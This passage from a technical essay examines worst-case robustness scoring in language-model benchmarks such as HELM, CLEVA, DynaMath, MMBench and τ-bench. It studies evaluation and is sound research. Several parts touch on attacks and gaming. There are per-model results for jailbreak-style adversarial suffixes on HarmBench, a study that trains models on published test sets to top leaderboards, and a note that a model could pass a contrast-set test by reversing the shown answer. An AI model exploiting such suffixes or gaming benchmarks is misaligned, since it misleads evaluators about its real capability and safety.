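They conclude that each model has its own weak spots. The results fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if chance largely determined which phrasing scored lowest.

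### Separating luck from wording

If a question's wording made no difference but the model chose its own words partly at random, 11 paraphrases would amount to 11 attempts at the same question, and the minimum would be the score of the worst attempt.

Errors by the judge have the same effect. If a model answers everything correctly but the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers at random, the model's average score is 95% however many versions of each question there are. Its worst-case score is 90% with two versions, 77% with five and 57% with 11. Mistakes in the model's favor don't make up for this, because a question the model always gets wrong counts as correct only if the judge is mistaken about every version.

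With graded scores, the loss depends on how much the scores vary. If chance alone gives them a standard deviation of five points, and they are normally distributed, the lowest of 11 will average about eight points below the mean. Llama-2-70B-chat's scores on RobustAlpacaEval had a standard deviation of 15.6 points across phrasings, and nobody knows how much of that was due to chance.

Cao and colleagues tested a remedy that shows how strongly the worst-case score responds to variation of any kind. Their voting method combines the model's word probabilities under all 11 phrasings to produce a single reply, so the worst, average and best scores are the same. With this method, Llama-2-13B-chat's worst-case score more than tripled, from 4.83 to 17.26, even though its average fell from 23.97 to 17.26.

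A tester can estimate how much chance contributes by sending the same prompt as many times as there are versions and taking the minimum over those runs. If a model averages 80%, but scores 60% on the worst of 11 identical runs and 50% on the worst of 11 paraphrases, chance would account for about 20 of the 30 points lost and wording for about 10. It is better to repeat every phrasing, because the original prompt may be unusually easy or hard. Doing so also allows a full breakdown of the variance. Cao and colleagues describe no repeated runs. For a two-version test like HELM's, asking each original question a second time would add only one query per instance.

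In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks. They kept the prompts the same, set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, which should have given identical answers. One of their measures counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all ten runs. This is HELM's minimum, taken over repeated runs of the same question instead of altered versions of it. Some results with solved examples in the prompt were as follows.

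| Model and task | Right in at least one run | Median run | Right in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, navigation | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college math | 39% | 38% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, college math | 88% | 69% | 44% |
| Llama-3-70B, college math | 85% | 54.5% | 22% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college math | 75% | 31.5% | 3% |

On college math, GPT-4o's worst-case score was 25 points below its median run, even though the input text was identical every time. Llama-3-70B was far more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo in a typical run, but its worst-case score was 12 points lower. A tester who had used ten paraphrases would probably have attributed these gaps to the wording.

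Overall accuracy hides much of this instability, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) gives a more recent example with GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature. In three runs with the same prompt, GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases it wrote changed for ten of the 43 requirements. Taking the minimum across runs would have counted the worst run for each of those ten.

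The randomness seems to come largely from how companies run their models. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without the usual techniques for speeding it up, the answers were identical every time. They suspect that answers from hosted services vary because the services process many users' requests together. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) still lists this variation as a known property of these systems, along with new methods for reducing it.

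Chance probably affected HELM's 2022 scores less than these examples suggest. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs were less stable, and many of HELM's scenarios ask for a single word or letter. But one-word answers can also vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across repeated runs and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. When a model assigns similar probabilities to a comment being toxic or not, they fall in that middle range, so chance could have lowered scores the most in scenarios like CivilComments.

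Repeated runs can't detect every false failure. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the apparent prompt sensitivity to scoring methods, including rigid matching that rejected correct answers because they were worded differently. If one phrasing leads a model to answer with a synonym that isn't on the list of accepted answers, the software will mark it wrong in every run, and the error will look like a real effect of wording. To catch it, a person or a more flexible grader has to reread the failed answers.

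## What became of the score in HELM's later benchmarks?

Stanford's researchers dropped the robustness score from their main language benchmark after a year. In December 2023 they released HELM Lite, a smaller benchmark that tests models only on the original wording of each question. Liang and colleagues explained that the robustness and fairness scores, at least "the simple ones" from the original benchmark, "were well correlated with accuracy".

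HELM's developers also made other cuts. HELM Lite uses one random draw of solved examples instead of three, which makes individual results noisier, though they hoped the averages across scenarios would stay stable. It leaves out calibration and language modeling because many newer commercial models don't give users the probabilities these tests need. It also leaves out information retrieval because MS MARCO was very expensive to run. The savings made room for medical exam questions, legal tasks and translation into English.

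Most of these cuts were due to cost or lack of access. The decision to drop alterations was instead based on the 2022 results, so readers can check it against those results.

### Was the correlation a good reason?

Part of the correlation between accuracy and robustness across HELM's 30 original models follows from HELM's definition of robustness, and the correlation didn't rule out large losses by individual models. TNLG v2 lost almost 34 points on NarrativeQA because of typing changes. HELM Lite still includes NarrativeQA, but it could not reveal a similar loss in a newer model.

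The correlation was also measured on different models from HELM Lite's and, in part, on different tasks. Of the models in HELM Lite's first release, only text-davinci-002 had been among the original 30. The new models included GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. Five of HELM Lite's ten scenarios came from the original core set, and the other five cover math (two scenarios), medicine, law and translation. Some of the new models were chat assistants, which occasionally lost points for adding too much text around a correct answer. The 2022 correlation could not show whether typos would make them do this more often.

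Results from a later HELM benchmark show how much a correlation can hide. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues scored 24 models by their average on five safety benchmarks, with no separate robustness score. As a side experiment, they gave nine models two versions of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. One version had plain requests, and the other had requests to which an automated attack had added a string of gibberish that makes models more likely to comply. A score of 1 means that two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judged every reply harmless. The last column below is the score on the modified requests divided by the score on the plain ones.

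| Model | Plain requests | With attack | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 | 90% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0.829 | 0.622 | 75% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.727 | 0.630 | 87% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.640 | 0.483 | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 | 44% |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 0.451 | 0.314 | 70% |

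The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.86, which most people would call strong. But GPT-4 Turbo lost a third of its score, while GPT-4o mini, which started five points lower, lost only a tenth. Anyone choosing between them on the plain requests alone would have picked GPT-4 Turbo, which was much easier to attack. Gibberish from an automated attack is far harsher than a typo, so the table can't be used to estimate how much HELM Lite's models would have lost to typing changes. It does show that the second score can add information even when the two are strongly correlated.

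#### The case for dropping it

Cost is a better reason for dropping the score than the correlation is. Each altered copy of a question requires another query, so even one copy per question would have doubled the cost of running HELM Lite, which was meant to be cheap.

HELM's typing recipe also doesn't suit some of the new scenarios well. Converting a math problem to lower case can turn one variable into another. The recipe's English word lists don't fit the translation items, where the text to be translated is in Czech, German, French, Hindi or Russian. Keeping the score would have meant writing new rules or leaving those scenarios out.

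Liang and colleagues wrote only that their simple metrics added little information beyond accuracy. The 2022 results suggest that a harder test, such as the contrast sets, would add more, since every model's score dropped significantly on the edited BoolQ questions. But HELM Lite didn't include a harder test either.

#### A better test of redundancy

The share of correct answers that a model keeps, which is its robustness divided by its accuracy, would have been more informative than the correlation. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their robustness scores are 76% and 68%. The first keeps 95% of its correct answers and the second keeps 85%. The standard error of that ten-point difference is about 1.5 points, so one ordinary HELM run would be enough to detect it.

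The robustness score would be redundant if models with similar accuracy always kept similar shares of it on altered inputs, but it would add information if some models kept less than others with similar accuracy in scenario after scenario. HELM's researchers could have checked this on the 2022 results without running new queries, then tested the alterations on a few newer models.

The comparison is fair only between models of similar accuracy. If a model's results on the two versions were unrelated, the share of correct answers it kept would equal its accuracy, so low accuracy alone would make a model look fragile.

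### Could HELM have kept the score at lower cost?

A few months before HELM Lite came out, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, 2023) studied how much of HELM's computation was necessary. They note that testing a single model could cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 hours of GPU time. Using published scores for 37 models, they repeatedly drew random subsets of questions or scenarios and checked how much the models' ranking changed.

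A tenth of HELM's questions produced nearly the same ranking of models as the full set, and even a four-hundredth sorted the models into roughly the right groups. The choice of scenarios mattered much more. With a different but equally reasonable set of 16 scenarios, HELM would quite likely have had a different winner. Perlitz and colleagues therefore advise benchmark designers to save money by cutting questions and to keep as many datasets as they can.

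They also found that neighboring models in the ranking often swapped places even when HELM used every question. They concluded that, for HELM as it stood, "discussing the top model is pointless". Part of the problem is the mean win rate, under which the top two models, text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere's medium-sized model.

Flash-HELM uses most of its computation on the strongest models. It first tests a new model on 20 examples. If the model clearly belongs near the bottom, the test stops there. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, then 200, then 1,000, and finally to the full set. On seven models not used to design it, Flash-HELM gave ranks close to HELM's with up to 200 times less computation.

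The results of Perlitz and colleagues suggest altering only some of the questions as a compromise, though they didn't study altered questions. In a scenario with 1,000 questions, three draws of solved examples and two versions of each question, HELM needs 6,000 queries per model. Using one draw reduces that to 2,000, and also removing the altered copies reduces it to 1,000. Altering only 100 of the questions would bring the total to 1,100, or 10% more than with no robustness test.

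With a sample of only 100, if typing changes turned 8% of a model's answers from right to wrong, the standard error would be about 2.7 points on one scenario and about 0.9 averaged over ten. That is too imprecise to rank models with similar losses, but precise enough to identify a model that lost twice as much as the others. A spot check like this would also have shown whether the correlation still held for newer models.

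### Which later suites measure robustness?

HELM's image suites kept a robustness score, but they calculate it without the per-instance minimum. The first suite came out a month before HELM Lite. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM), Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested 26 models that generate pictures from written descriptions. To measure robustness, they added typos to captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and measured how much the average score changed. Both software and human raters scored the pictures. At least five people rated how well each picture matched its caption, on a scale from 1 to 5.

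About half the models scored lower with typos, by at most 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to such changes. For comparison, translating the captions into Hindi lowered the score of DALL-E 2, which matched captions best, by 2.64 points.

Using a change in averages makes sense for picture generators because their output is partly random. Two pictures from the same caption can differ in quality, and taking the minimum would have counted this variation as damage from typos. About half the models scored lower with typos, as they would if typos had no effect and scores varied only by chance.

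Under this rule, improvements on some captions can cancel out failures on others. Even without such improvements, an average loss of 0.2 points is ambiguous in a way that would matter to a user. It could mean slightly worse pictures throughout, or that one caption in 20 went from a perfect match to a complete failure.

*VHELM* (2024) is the suite for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It uses a broader definition of robustness. It adds typos to questions from the A-OKVQA and VQAv2 datasets, and it also tests models on sketches, unusual images and leading questions. One pair of leading questions, both ending in "right?", asks whether two squares are the same color and whether they are *not* the same color, so a model that always agrees will get one of them wrong.

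*VHELM* averages the scores over all instances in each scenario and ranks models by mean win rate. A model that agrees with both leading questions can therefore get credit for one of them, whereas HELM's minimum would give it none. The score for misspelled questions is an average over those questions alone, so it can be low either because typos confuse the model or because the model couldn't answer the original questions. To tell which, a reader has to look up the model's accuracy on the original questions.

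Only four of the 22 models in VHELM had any published robustness results beforehand. GPT-4o came close to leading on most of the nine qualities that VHELM measures, but it did worse than other models on robustness, bias and toxicity. This is some evidence that the most capable model isn't necessarily the most robust. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was sensitive to typos, because VHELM's robustness ranking also covers sketches, unusual images and leading questions.

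*AHELM* (2025) extended the approach to models that process sound and covers ten qualities. Robustness appears to be one of them, tested with noisy recordings instead of misspelled text.

The newer text suites seem to have followed HELM Lite in not scoring models on altered inputs. HELM Capabilities, a 2025 successor with harder tests of knowledge and reasoning, appears to have no such score. The medical benchmark *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also appears to lack one, although misspellings and abbreviations are common in doctors' notes. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) combines seven Arabic benchmarks, and its published method includes no alterations, so it does not show how well models cope with typing mistakes in Arabic.

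### Could altered questions have exposed cheating?

HELM publishes its test questions, prompts and answers so that anyone can check the results. This also makes cheating easy, because a developer can train a model on the test itself. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately with HELM Lite in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*. They trained small versions of three old models (BART, T5 and GPT-2), all with fewer than 250 million parameters, on the test sets until the models had memorized the answers.

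In one experiment, each model was trained on nine of the ten scenarios, with the tenth held back. The table compares some results for a 69-million-parameter version of BART with the best scores on the HELM Lite leaderboard in May 2025.

| Scenario | Best leaderboard score | Small BART model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 95.6% | 98.0% |
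| MATH (competition math) | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| OpenBookQA (held back) | 97.2% | 0.0% |

The model beat the leaders on all nine scenarios it had trained on. On OpenBookQA, which it had never seen, it got nothing right. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model was probably not producing valid answers.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks should be supplemented with private or regularly changing tests. They did not try altered questions, so their experiments don't show whether HELM's old robustness score would have caught the cheating. It plausibly would have, because a model that has memorized the exact text of a question might not recall the answer when the question is misspelled. Its robustness score would then fall far below its accuracy.

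One result in their tables suggests otherwise. HELM Lite has two versions of NaturalQuestions, one that supplies a relevant passage with each question and one that doesn't. When Hasan and colleagues trained on one version and held back the other, two of the three BART models still scored about 70% on the version they hadn't seen, while the third scored only 10% to 15%. The two high scores are most likely due to memorized answers, because the versions share many questions. If a model can still give memorized answers when a whole passage is added or removed, it could probably do so after a few typos and extra spaces are added.

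Contrast sets would be a more promising way to catch memorization. When an edit changes the correct answer, a model that recites the memorized one gets the edited version wrong, and taking the minimum of the two scores gives it zero for the pair. This works only while the edited questions stay private, because someone trying to cheat could train on them too. HELM's typing rules have the same weakness because the code is public, so anyone could generate misspelled copies of the test questions and train on them.

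### Maintenance mode

HELM's researchers are now unlikely to bring the score back. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, which took effect on 1 June 2026, the project adds no new features to the software and no new evaluations to its leaderboards. Volunteers maintain the code when they have time. They still accept fixes for significant bugs, as well as contributions that let the software run notable new models and scenarios.

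HELM's existing code and leaderboards remain available, so a researcher can still run its typing changes on a current model and calculate the minimum, but the result won't appear on an official leaderboard. Repeating the 2022 tests on the original commercial models may be impossible, because companies retire old models and change the interfaces that HELM relies on. According to the policy, some scenarios may stop working for the same reason, and users should test them first. Anyone who wants to develop the score further can copy and modify the software under its open-source license, as long as they don't claim Stanford's endorsement.

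## Which other benchmarks score a model by its worst case?

CLEVA, a benchmark for Chinese, took its worst-case rule directly from HELM. DynaMath applies the same rule to math problems with changed numbers and diagrams, MMBench applies it to multiple-choice questions with reordered options, and some medical and agent benchmarks apply it to repeated runs of an unchanged task. COMPL-AI, which tests models against the European Union's AI Act, alters questions much as HELM does but averages the results.

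### HELM's rule in Chinese

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adopted all seven of HELM's metrics in *CLEVA* and added diversity and privacy. They state that their robustness score follows HELM, and it uses the same per-instance minimum.

HELM's typing recipe would do almost nothing to Chinese text, so they wrote a new one that combines three changes:

1. Replace words with synonyms, with probability 0.3.
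2. Replace words with others that have the same pinyin (spelling in Roman letters) apart from the tones, with probability 0.05.
3. Swap characters, with probability 0.05.

The second change imitates a mistake that is common because many people type Chinese by entering pinyin and picking characters from a list. The first change, which replaces words with synonyms, is harsher than anything in HELM's core recipe. If every word in a 20-word sentence had a synonym, it would replace six on average. Because synonyms can damage the meaning, a large drop in score on CLEVA is weaker evidence of a fault in the model than a large drop on HELM.

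CLEVA's fairness score also uses the minimum. Its four rules convert simplified characters to traditional ones, translate Mandarin into Cantonese, change names and swap gendered terms. Li and colleagues ranked 23 models but left most of the commercial ones, including GPT-4, out of the robustness and fairness rankings, apparently because of the cost of altered copies. The robustness ranking roughly matched the accuracy ranking, though Meta's LLaMA was an exception. The fairness ranking was mostly different, possibly because many models had been trained on little traditional Chinese.

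Both scores followed accuracy closely in HELM's 2022 results, and its developers gave this as their reason for dropping them. Li and colleagues found that one of the two no longer followed accuracy closely when the alterations included a different script. The choice of alterations evidently affects how much information a worst-case score adds beyond accuracy.

CLEVA also varies the prompt format, which HELM's score holds constant. It has about four prompt templates per test set, averages a model's score for each template, and reports the lowest and highest averages. The lowest average is a minimum for the whole dataset, unlike the robustness score.

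### COMPL-AI: similar alterations, averaged

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) turns this and other requirements into tests for language models, though the tests are not an official audit.

For robustness, they took 500 questions from MMLU and applied ten alterations separately, including lower case, misspellings, extra spaces, filler words, synonyms and dialect changes. Nearly all ten have counterparts in HELM's software, although the description of the test doesn't mention HELM. The score is the average over the alterations of

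$$\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\text{accuracy on altered questions}}{\text{accuracy on original questions}}\Big\}.$$

The minimum in this formula only stops the ratio from exceeding 1. It doesn't pick out the worst version of anything.

All 11 models with a result scored between 0.94 and 1.00, but the measure makes high scores easy to get. Questions that a model gets right only after an alteration cancel out those it gets wrong only after an alteration. If one alteration halved a model's accuracy and the other nine had no effect, the model would still score 0.95. A model that guessed among four options would score about 1, because its accuracy would be about 25% with or without the alterations. Reporting the lowest of the ten ratios as well would have required no extra queries and would have been closer to what the Act addresses.

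COMPL-AI uses the BoolQ and IMDB contrast sets, as HELM does, but again doesn't take the minimum score across versions of an item. The prompt shows the original item with its correct answer, followed by the edited item, and the score is accuracy on the edited item.

| Model | Ten alterations of MMLU | BoolQ contrast set | IMDB contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.00 | 86.7% | 98.5% |
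| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 65.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.99 | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 0.99 | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.98 | 28.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.94 | 25.0% | 40.0% |

The correct answer to the edited item is always the opposite of the one in the prompt, so a model could score 100% by reversing that answer without reading the text. A model that always copied the answer would score zero. Mistral probably copied it most of the time, because its 12% on IMDB is far below the 50% expected from guessing. HELM's version of the test is harder to game because the model answers the two items separately and must get both right.

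The BoolQ column is also imprecise. Its scores are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests a test of only about 60 items and a standard error of around six points.

### Ten variants of the same math problem

In DynaMath, a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves all ten variants. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMath*, built the benchmark for vision-language models after other researchers had found that language models often fail simple text problems when the numbers change. They wrote 501 seed questions as short programs. Each run of a program draws new values, shapes or functions, produces the diagram to match and calculates the correct answer. The worst-case accuracy is

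$$A_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{501}\sum_{i=1}^{501}\ \min_{1\le j\le 10}\ \mathbb{1}\big[\text{Ans}(i,j)=\text{GT}(i,j)\big],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the model's answer to variant $j$ of question $i$ matches the correct one, $\text{GT}(i,j)$, and 0 otherwise. Each variant has its own correct answer, a detail that is missing from HELM's printed formula.

Zou and colleagues also divide the worst-case accuracy by the average accuracy over all 5,010 variants and call the result reasoning robustness. The ratios below come from their two accuracy figures.

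| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 55.1% | 28.3% | 0.51 |
| InternVL2 (76B) | 54.0% | 24.6% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 44.0% | 13.0% | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 16.6% | 1.8% | 0.11 |

The table covers only models from 2024 or earlier. Like the share of correct answers kept in HELM's results, the ratio in the last column tends to rise with accuracy, so part of the stronger models' advantage there comes from higher accuracy. The ratio would be $p^9$ for a model that solved each variant independently with probability $p$. Independent answers would have given GPT-4o a worst-case accuracy of about 1%, but it got 34.7% because it solved some problems reliably and failed repeatedly on others.

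One failure involves a question that shows the graph of $|x-a|$, which has a sharp corner at $x=a$, and asks whether the function is differentiable at $x=0$. GPT-4o answered correctly for some values of $a$, but for many others it wrongly placed the corner at $x=0$.

Zou and colleagues asked four models 501 questions five times each to find out how much of the drop was due to chance. Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 repeated their first answer about 99% of the time, GPT-4o 94.1% and Gemini 92.5%. The researchers take these figures as evidence that chance plays a small part, but even small rates of random change add up across ten variants. If 5.9% of GPT-4o's answers changed at random, nearly half of the seed questions would have at least one changed answer among their ten variants.

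Their count of consistent failures is better evidence. A consistent failure is a seed question that a model can solve in some variants but gets wrong in another on every repetition. These made up 21.8% of the questions for GPT-4o, 18.4% for Gemini, 29.9% for Qwen2-VL and 28.3% for InternVL2, which is more than bad luck can easily explain.

The variants may also differ in difficulty. Textbook authors pick numbers that work out neatly, which DynaMath's programs mostly don't do. Calculation mistakes made up 18.9% of the errors that Zou and colleagues analyzed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they attribute these mistakes to the randomly drawn numbers. A model that fails only the variant with the hardest arithmetic gets no credit for the question, although its reasoning may have been the same on every variant. People might lose points this way too, but the study reports no worst-case score for its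 twenty students, who averaged 77.3% on two variants of each question.

### Rotating the answer options

MMBench tests vision-language models on more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures. In CircularEval, its scoring method, the model has to pick the right answer wherever it appears in the list. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *MMBench*, ask each question as many times as it has options, moving the first option to the end of the list each time. With $N_i$ options for question $i$, the score is

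$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{1\le r\le N_i}\ \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the model picks the right option in rotation } r\big].$$

Liu and colleagues introduced CircularEval because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, and because some models favor a particular letter. Under CircularEval, a model that guesses gets all four rotations right with probability $0.25^4$, or 0.4%, and a model that always picks A scores zero because it is right in only one rotation.

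| Model | One pass | All rotations | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85.1% | 74.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 4.7 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 82.6% | 70.9% | 11.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 75.8% | 67.2% | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 73.7% | 62.5% | 11.2 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% | 34.1 |

InternLM-XComposer2, an open model, scored slightly below GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Max with one pass but above both when every rotation counted. Later models improved on these results. GPT-4o reached 84.8% on MMBench's leaderboard, according to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025).

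Some of the drop comes from CircularEval removing lucky guesses, rather than from sensitivity to the order of the options. Suppose every question had four options and a model knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest. Even if the order had no effect on it, the model would score 85% with one pass and just over 80% when it had to be right in every rotation. Lost guesses could explain about half of GPT-4V's drop and all of InternLM-XComposer2's.

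Some questions have only two or three options, so they have fewer rotations and are easier to pass. A model guessing at random gets a two-option question right in both rotations a quarter of the time. A model's score therefore depends partly on the mix of questions.

Refusals count as failures too. GPT-4V declined to answer in 1.8% of passes, mostly when asked to name a celebrity. Answering all of those correctly would have raised its score on the separate test set from 74.3% to 76.2%. This small difference reflects a company's policy on privacy rather than how well the model reads pictures.

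A tester running CircularEval can stop at the first wrong answer, so not every question needs all its rotations. The same shortcut would work for HELM's minimum on questions scored right or wrong. If a model fails the original, the tester could skip the altered copy, but would then no longer know the model's accuracy on the altered copies alone.

### Repeating the same task

Two benchmarks measure the worst case over repeated attempts at the same task, where results vary at random. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents that use software tools to help customers, introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of $k$ attempts. HealthBench (2025), a medical benchmark from OpenAI, uses worst-at-k, the expected score of the worst of $k$ replies to the same conversation.

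If an agent succeeds in $c$ out of $n$ attempts at a task, the usual estimate of pass^k is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. The benchmark averages this over tasks. The similarly named pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the probability that *at least one* of $k$ attempts succeeds. For an agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts, the two measures move in opposite directions.

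| Number of attempts, $k$ | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 98% | 62% |
| 5 | 100% | 22% |
| 8 | 100% | 2% |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can run automatic checks on several attempts and keep one that works, while pass^k is a better fit for an airline whose agent has to handle the same request correctly for every customer.

Worst-at-k extends the idea to graded scores. If the $n$ scores for one conversation, from lowest to highest, are $s_{(1)},\dots,s_{(n)}$, the expected lowest of $k$ is

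$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} s_{(i)}\binom{n-i}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The score $s_{(i)}$ is the lowest in a selection when the other $k-1$ scores all come from the $n-i$ above it. When every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to pass^k.

HealthBench scores models on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by physicians. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were a third lower than their averages. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied worst-at-k to 60 clinical cases with ten replies each. At $k=10$, scores fell by about a third for MedGPT, a specialized medical model, and by two-thirds for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

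With only ten replies per case, worst-at-10 is the lowest score a model received on that case, so one unusually bad reply or one grading mistake decides the result. The drop is still worrying for medicine. A patient who asks once can expect the average score, but if ten patients ask about the same problem, one of them will get the worst of the ten replies.

#### Why this is not robustness to wording

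Pass^k and worst-at-k can miss a model's sensitivity to typos entirely, because every attempt uses the same task. Suppose model P always gives the same answer to the same text but often fails on misspelled text, while model Q handles both equally well but has a 10% chance of error on each attempt. Suppose also that P gets a misspelled question right only if it also gets the original right.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, misspelled | Right in eight repeats of the original | Right in both versions |
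|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Q | 90% | 90% | 43% | 81% |

P looks far more reliable than Q when a tester repeats the question but far less robust when the tester misspells it, so neither measure can replace the other.

The distinction is less clear for τ-bench, where an agent talks with a customer simulated by another language model. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the tasks come from online retail and airline booking and require several turns of conversation, use of a database and confirmation from the customer. The customer's goal stays the same between attempts but the wording can change, so a failure may be due to the agent's own randomness or to an awkward message from the customer.

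The customer's dialect may also matter. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) estimates the quality of τ-bench's simulated users at 0.88 for Standard American English and 0.80 for African American Vernacular English, and assigns 1.00 to benchmarks that don't simulate a user. Some of an agent's apparent unreliability could therefore come from the simulator.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (September 2026) reports an agent's lowest score over several seeds, the numbers that fix a test's random choices. Its "reliability gap" is the difference between the agent's average score under ordinary conditions and its worst score at the hardest difficulty level. The gap reflects both harder tasks and bad luck, so a large gap doesn't show that an agent is erratic.

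The same work describes the lowest score as an estimate of the "deployment floor", but an untested seed could produce something worse. It also reports the share of runs that score at least 0.9, which it compares to pass^k. Unlike pass^k, this share doesn't fall as the tester adds runs.

### Training models for the worst case

If a benchmark scores models by their worst case, developers can try to improve worst-case performance in training. Fu and Barez (2025) tried this in *Same Question, Different Words* using latent adversarial paraphrasing, and tested the results on RobustAlpacaEval, which has 100 requests, each phrased 11 ways.

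Cao and colleagues had found no good way to predict the worst phrasing, but Fu and Barez found a weak clue in Llama-2-13B-chat's internal representations, the lists of numbers the model converts text into. The representation of the worst phrasing tended to be unusually far from that of the original request, and the quality of the reply tended to drop more as this distance grew (rank correlation 0.36).

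Their method imitates distant paraphrases without writing any. It adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the internal representation of a request and alternates between two steps. The first step finds a large disturbance that hardly changes the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the desired reply:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lvert J_\delta-J_0\rvert\le\varepsilon,$$

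where $J_0$ is the loss without the disturbance, $J_\delta$ the loss with it, and $\varepsilon$ a small allowance. The limit is there to preserve the meaning, on the assumption that a true paraphrase barely changes the loss. The second step keeps $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the model to reduce $J_\delta$.

Fu and Barez train a model on the largest changes to an input that do little damage, whereas Mądry and colleagues train on the changes that do the most damage. Fu and Barez's method therefore trains on the worst inputs only indirectly.

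The table gives worst-case win rates, in percent, against GPT-4's reply to the original request.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B (40 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Adding paraphrases to the training data | 1.77 | 1.64 | 2.50 |
| Rewarding consistent replies to paraphrases | 3.09 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 1.99 | 1.59 | 4.01 |

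The new method gained between 0.55 and 3.97 points over ordinary fine-tuning, which Fu and Barez summarize as 0.5 to 4, but a simpler method did better on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The gains also amount to very few requests. In a sample of 100, each request contributes at most one point, so 0.55 points is about half a request. The largest gain comes from a sample of 40, where each request is worth up to 2.5 points, so changes in fewer than two requests could account for the whole improvement. In a separate comparison on Llama-3-8B, the method's worst-case win rate was 4.98 instead of 1.99, a bigger difference than most of the gains.

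The evidence that the method helps with typical phrasings is stronger. Fu and Barez fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B with their method and another in the ordinary way, then trained both on which of two replies people prefer. The average win rate was 31.53% with their method and 24.61% with ordinary fine-tuning, and the worst-case rates were 5.12% and 4.83%.

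## What do critics of the minimum propose instead?

Critics have proposed replacing the minimum with the best score over many prompts, the average, the range from worst to best, the share of the score lost, or a low quantile (a score that only a small share of prompts fall below). Each alternative avoids some fault of the minimum but usually has a different one. Most of these critics objected that HELM and similar benchmarks use one prompt format per task, and they needed a way to summarize results from many formats. Few were criticizing HELM's robustness score itself.

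Almost all of these rules average a model's scores over the whole test before comparing prompts. They are therefore closer to the per-dataset minimum than to HELM's per-instance minimum, and they can't show whether a model gets the same questions right with every prompt.

### Different scores for different users
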